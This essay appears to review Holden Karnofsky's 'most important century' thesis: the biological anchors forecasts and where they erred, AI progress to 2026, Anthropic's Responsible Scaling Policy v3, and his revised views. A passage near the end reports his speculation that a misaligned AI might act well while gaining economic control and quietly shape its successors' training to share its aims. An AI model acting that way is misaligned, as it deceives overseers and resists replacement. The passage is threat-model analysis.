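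In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard. He didn't expect anyone to build transformative AI through one gigantic training run. He thought it more likely that useful narrow systems would attract money and talent, spread through the economy and gradually become less narrow. He also didn't think computation was the only obstacle, since good training data might be hard to get.

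He used the method to rule out extreme answers. According to Cotra's projections, by 2060 companies would have enough computing power to afford almost any training run they might need. Researchers would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems, and he would be mildly surprised if they still hadn't succeeded. The table compares his estimates with the two reports and with the range he said he could sympathise with.

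| By | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he found defensible | Biological anchors | Davidson's priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | over 10% | 10–50% | over 10% | 8% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25–75% | about 50% (by 2055) | 13% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% | about 80% | 20% |

Karnofsky would normally translate mild surprise into a 60–65% probability. He lowered it to 50% here because he felt such a striking claim carried a burden of proof. He also suspected that the method put the date too late, but stayed close to that date out of caution.

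In March 2022 Karnofsky defended the lower end of his range in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, who published it on his blog as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't see how anyone could put the probability of transformative AI this century below about one in three. He argued that biological anchors pointed to this century however one ran the analysis, as did surveys of experts, the forecasting site Metaculus and simple extrapolations of economic growth. He thought specific arguments for a date after 2100 were "reasonably close to nonexistent". He compared the situation to early January 2020, when nobody could be sure about COVID but people already had enough information to be highly alert.

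These sources are less independent than they look, since forecasters on Metaculus could read Cotra's report and the experts had seen the same recent progress in AI. But Karnofsky was defending only the date, and his estimate of one in three was modest. Multiplying it by his two other probabilities, each one half, gives about 8% for the full claim.

### What the forecast got wrong

Five years later, the clearest error in biological anchors is that it forecast slower progress than has occurred. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and with forecasting prices and spending fairly accurately. He draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked Davidson's updated version of the model against measurements by the research group Epoch AI.

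Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation (raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Raw computation grew faster than they expected, partly because companies ran their training for longer, but most of the gap came from algorithms. They had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

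Small differences in yearly growth matter a great deal because the gap to be closed is so large. Alexander puts it at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Closing it takes about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new measurements into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a paper that measured how quickly the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, had fallen. It halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress in her model because researchers could aim directly at a target as narrow as matching AlexNet. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks, where more remains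 to discover, than on easy ones like this.

Some critics had seen the weakness. According to Alexander, the blogger Nostalgebraist said a seemingly complicated model might depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra used single values for uncertain quantities, which made the model too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance that the AI it was forecasting would arrive as early as the middle of today's forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculations irrelevant. That hasn't happened, but his expectation of an earlier date now looks better than Cotra's.

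The corrected model's success could also be partly luck. A reader of Alexander's essay suggested that social pressure had already determined what date would sound reasonable, so if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress better, she might have adjusted something else. No one can check this. But the error weakens Karnofsky's use of the model as a bound. He said he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, and a middle estimate of 2030 implies a chance above 50%.

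### AI and the economy by late 2026

PASTA has to do every kind of work that research needs, so progress on one kind doesn't show that the rest will follow. The evidence is strongest for software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*, so it had to build longer ones. In February 2026 its highest estimate was 14 hours 30 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with four minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. For an 80% success rate, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was only about an hour. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated that these task lengths were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold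 before 2024, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

AI's progress in mathematics has been just as striking. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, and had already helped to solve problems that had long been open. Solving an open problem is original research, so it is now hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know.

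Both fields have answers that a computer can check, which makes them unusually easy to train for. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, capabilities have clearly improved faster since 2024, when companies released models trained to reason at length, but this acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

Much of PASTA is that harder kind of work, including choosing what to investigate and judging what the results mean. These measures also don't require a model to run physical experiments, where the bottleneck objection is strongest.

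World economic growth hasn't visibly changed. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 put it at 3.3% in 2024 and forecast 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, about a tenth of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. In 2021 Karnofsky thought it reasonable to ask why AI wasn't already speeding up the economy if AI was about to transform it, and said this made him especially sceptical that the transformation would come before 2036. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, but the question remains open. Rapid AI progress without faster economic growth would fit persistent bottlenecks, but it would also fit the early years of an explosion, because growth in the simple model stays close to normal until shortly before the end.

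## What Karnofsky did with the argument and what he has revised

### The advice of 2021

Karnofsky found it hard to say what readers who accepted the forecast should do, because the same action could look essential or harmful depending on what someone feared most.

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky ranked four ways the transition might go. In the worst, misaligned AI pushes humans aside. In the second worst, rival countries with very advanced technology race to copy digital people and expand, which could lead to war or leave one person permanently in charge of much of the galaxy. In the second best, the countries negotiate, perhaps agreeing on how many digital people each can create. In the best, they put off every irreversible step and take a long time to decide together what they want, a process the philosopher Toby Ord calls the Long Reflection.

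People who take what Karnofsky called the "caution" frame want to avoid the first two outcomes by slowing AI development. They might try to build trust between the great powers, or discourage investors from putting so much money into AI. People who take the "competition" frame care most about who develops advanced AI first, so they might try to speed up development in a democracy or at a company with wise leaders. Each group may think the other is making things worse.

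Karnofsky took both frames seriously, but he feared that most people would overrate competition. He thought that helping good guys beat bad guys is more exciting than helping everyone avoid an accident, that people are too confident about who the good guys are, and that competing can be lucrative.

The choice depends heavily on how hard AI is to align, and experts disagreed widely about that. In one informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others above 95%.

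Karnofsky still recommended technical research on alignment, research on open strategic questions, efforts to make governments and societies more humane, and building a community of people who took the risks seriously. He didn't think money was the main constraint, and wrote that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let us all breathe easy.

Karnofsky later worried that spreading these ideas could do harm, because a listener might understand that AI will be powerful, miss that it might be misaligned, and rush to help their own side build it first. The series carried that risk, since it gave much more space to how much AI could do than to why it might go wrong.

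In *Call to Vigilance* (2021), Karnofsky described his mood as "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". He asked readers to learn about AI and related policy, move their careers in a relevant direction when they had the chance, and meet others with the same interests. He also asked them to fill in a form about their skills.

### What the series changed at Open Philanthropy

The form is the most direct link between the series and Karnofsky's work as a grantmaker. He explained that he and his colleagues were often looking for a particular kind of person, perhaps to fill a job at an organisation they funded, but didn't know who was available. The series could help them find such people.

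The series can't explain why Open Philanthropy took up AI, because the organisation was already acting on the thesis when Karnofsky began writing. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI, which he discussed in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, came several years before the series. The grant may be a result of belief in the thesis, but it isn't evidence of the posts' influence.

The organisation had directed more than $4 billion by the time 80,000 Hours recorded the interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025. That figure covers every cause it funds, so it also doesn't show how much money the thesis influenced.

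Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board for four years. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, told him that OpenAI had lived up to perhaps 40% of its early promises and that many people felt duped, Karnofsky replied that he had opinions about what happened there but didn't want to discuss them on the podcast. He said only that one pledge or one clever governance structure is a bad reason to trust any AI company.

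He was more open about how hard it had been to tell whether the AI grants worked. Open Philanthropy was supporting theoretical research and community building, and he said it had "no idea how our work was going". Although he thinks AI may decide the future of the galaxy, he called farm animal welfare Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. In that programme, campaigners got companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Its success later shaped his approach to AI companies.

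### From vigilance to specific jobs

Over the next two years Karnofsky filled in much of what the series had left out. He published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes in June 2022 and *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that November. By February 2023 he had moved on to practical advice, with separate posts on jobs, what AI companies could do and what major governments could do.

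In a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky grouped the useful work under alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and having a successful and careful AI company. The last belongs largely to the competition frame, and he was arguing for its value well before he joined such a company.

In his January 2024 post, *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, Karnofsky said that useful jobs had become easier to point to. After that he largely stopped blogging. On Cold Takes' *About* page, he says he doesn't expect to write many new pieces, or any, though he thinks a lot of the old ones are worth reading. He has never published a retrospective on the series, so readers have to piece together his reassessment from interviews and a long 2026 post he wrote about Anthropic's safety policy.

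Karnofsky commented most sharply on his old advice in the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he called the question of what to do "the lamest part" of the series and said he had freely admitted this at the time. In 2021 people who wanted to help could mostly theorise or try to persuade others, and they seldom learned whether they had achieved anything. By 2025 he could list dozens of projects with clear goals, such as deliberately training a model to deceive and then testing which methods caught it. He was saying that the situation had changed, and he didn't claim that vigilance had been the wrong advice when there was little else to recommend.

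### If-then commitments

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with Paul Christiano and METR on a way for companies to act cautiously before any law required it. A company would make if-then commitments, promising to have a particular protection in place if its AI could do some dangerous thing. For instance, if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company would make it hard for users to get around the model's safety rules (jailbreaking). Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Karnofsky later argued for if-then commitments as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

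The approach has the advantage over the series that people don't have to agree on a date. A promise that takes effect when a model reaches a certain ability works equally well whether that happens in 2027 or 2060, and someone who thinks it will never happen loses nothing by making it. Karnofsky hoped this would bring in people who didn't share his estimates of the risk.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he had three goals. He wanted companies to work harder on safety to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards, governments to be able to later require measures that companies had already tried, and everyone to get a clearer shared picture of how dangerous AI was becoming. He says that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal.

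### The case for joining Anthropic, and against

Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where his wife is president, in January 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that only a leading AI company can reduce risk in certain ways. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can attract talented people by behaving responsibly, which pushes other companies to do the same. It can also tell the world what the most powerful models do in practice. A few years earlier, he hadn't been sure that any company could do all this and stay competitive. By the time of the interview, he thought Anthropic was managing it, but said this might not last.

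Karnofsky disagrees with the many people who worry about AI and think it is wrong to help build it. They argue that each company would like to slow down but keeps going because the others do, so every company that races is part of the problem. He accepts the moral reasoning but says the AI industry doesn't fit that description, because too many of those involved don't believe in the risks, or don't care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He thinks that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly.

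Wiblin suggested that the critics' picture had been more accurate in 2019, when there were few serious AI companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal would have slowed things more then, but he thought the extra time would have been less useful because nobody was doing much with it.

This is a fairly good answer to the claim that leaving would stop the race, but it does less to show that joining is harmless. Karnofsky concedes that people motivated by safety add to the talent working on more powerful AI, and says he would like AI to move more slowly, all else equal. His case therefore depends on Anthropic's safety work doing more good than the extra speed does harm. The evidence on that is hard to interpret. Other companies have widely adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but as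 he acknowledges, some critics see it as a commercial improvement that did little for safety.

His 2021 warnings also apply to him. He wrote that people would be overconfident about who the good guys were, and would be drawn to competition because it paid. He now works for Anthropic, which he considers unusually responsible and in which his family has a large financial stake. He doesn't claim to be neutral. One reason he gives for the move is that a nonprofit's main advantage is its independence, and nobody would have thought him independent wherever he worked. This helps explain his choice of employer, but it gives outsiders no extra reason to trust his judgement of Anthropic. He advises them to look at everything a company has done, and says they can do good work on AI safety without trusting any AI company.

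Karnofsky uses the campaigns for cage-free eggs as his model for what AI companies might do. Food companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap, and he estimated that about half of the pledges, maybe more, had been kept. He thinks AI companies could likewise take many cheap steps that would make everyone safer without making them lose the race. Keeping half of the egg pledges still helps a great many hens, but one careless AI company could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, however well the others behaved. Karnofsky knows this, and says he sees no way to get the risk really low without government policy.

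### Rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy

He began pushing for a new version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, the month after he arrived. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, credits him with leading the new version's development.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best where its targets were ambitious but achievable. Protecting against jailbreaks required many parts of Anthropic to cooperate, and he doubts the company would have got as far without a public commitment. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

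People generally understood the policy to mean that once Anthropic's models reached the higher capability thresholds, the company would have to protect them from theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with much the same effect. Staff also knew that announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure to conclude that models were safe.

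He admits some specific errors:

- He and METR had imagined a single point at which AI became dangerous, late enough that the evidence would persuade governments and early enough to prevent serious harm. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.
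- He had put too much emphasis on stopping people from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He still thinks this extremely important, but he now has a better idea of how hard it is to keep out the strongest attackers, and worries that it drew effort away from more ordinary security.
- He had expected companies to revise their policies freely. Instead, many people came to regard any loosening as a betrayal.

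The first error matters most for the series. In 2021 he told readers to stay alert until it was clearer what to do. If years can pass in which nobody can show that AI is safe or that it is dangerous, the important decisions may come before it is clear what to do.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone. It drops the implied promise to pause by itself. Anthropic instead publishes reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals it thinks it can reach.

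In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made these commitments. On the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had chosen careers based on it. A third was astonished that so few people mentioned the money Karnofsky's family stood to make.

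Karnofsky replied that everything he had written about if-then commitments relied on governments eventually acting, and generally discussed escape clauses for companies whose rivals ignored the rules. His Carnegie paper does contain such a clause, though he also wrote there that companies would delay development if they needed to. The commenter who had spoken to many employees agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent, and said the complaint was about what others at Anthropic had said. This seems fair, because the record supports Karnofsky's account of his own views much better than it supports the idea that Anthropic had made its position clear. He accepts that the company is responsible for the misleading impression.

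But the original escape clause was more demanding than he suggests in his defence. METR's version would have required a company to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks such an announcement would probably have alarmed nobody and made safety commitments look easy to abandon. Under the new policy, Anthropic must explain in a risk report why it went ahead with a high-risk model and what it did to raise awareness and encourage regulation.

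Some commenters thought he was treating the lack of political will as fixed, when Anthropic could help change it by saying loudly that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky says he constantly tells people that the situation is terrifying. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development until companies could make a strong case that it was safe to continue. He also said that repeating this doesn't seem to have much effect. But his critics want the company itself to speak out, and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive would carry more weight than one by an adviser.

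### What he now says about the thesis

Karnofsky's explicit retractions are nearly all about how to design safety policies. He has not withdrawn either part of his claim about this century, and he was still discussing it under its old name on the Clearer Thinking podcast in August 2025. His changes to the core argument have mostly been changes of emphasis.

Karnofsky still thinks that humans run the world because they invent things, and that AI able to do the same could take over or enable someone else to. But he now talks less about AI that can automate all of science and more about AI that can automate AI research, partly because progress in automating AI research is easier to measure. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody was putting great effort every day into getting AI to design robots and recording how well it did, whereas AI companies were constantly trying to automate their own work.

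Karnofsky thinks that if AI could match human AI researchers, there would be about a 50% chance of what he calls a capabilities explosion, in which companies make at least several years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, within six to twelve months. He asks us to imagine a company with a few dozen outstanding researchers suddenly getting a million more. Sceptics reply that the new researchers would all be waiting for the same computers to run their experiments. Karnofsky answers that companies pay enormous sums for one more top researcher, so talent must matter even when computers are scarce. This shows that the next researcher is valuable, but it is little evidence for the value of the millionth, who would have almost no computing power to use. He also expects companies to reorganise around their new strengths and look for improvements that need less computation. Given how little anyone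 knows, an even chance seems reasonable.

He has also become more worried about people using AI to seize power. In 2021 he ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome, but a footnote allowed that a world run by people who deliberately inflicted suffering could be worse. By 2025 he thought a human takeover was probably less likely than an AI takeover, though perhaps not by much, and guessed that it would be worse. He said people concerned about AI had focused a little too much on misalignment. The series had already described how such a takeover might become permanent, with a ruler making digital copies of himself to supervise everyone forever.

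Karnofsky suggested that a misaligned AI's best strategy for winning might be to do nothing wrong at all and wait while people handed it more and more of the economy. If a newer model was about to replace it, it might quietly interfere with its successors' training so that they shared its aims. A biological attack would be one of its worst options, because people would notice the danger while they could still switch it off. If he is right, good behaviour by today's models is only weak evidence that they are safe.

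Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10, yet 80,000 Hours reports that he sees about a 50% chance of things going well even if we remain reckless. He thinks AI of about human ability might be only partly misaligned, and that a few months of its work could provide millions of person-years of research on making its successors safe.

In his 2026 post, Karnofsky doesn't give a new date for transformative AI, but he reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that, within two years, AI would reach the policy's higher thresholds for weapons and for AI research. He also considered rewriting the policy urgent, and thought the last possible moment to do so could come relatively soon. Crossing those thresholds would not mean automating all of science, so this is not directly comparable with his 2021 estimate of a better than 10% chance of transformative AI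 by 2036. Still, it suggests that he is now planning for a much earlier date.
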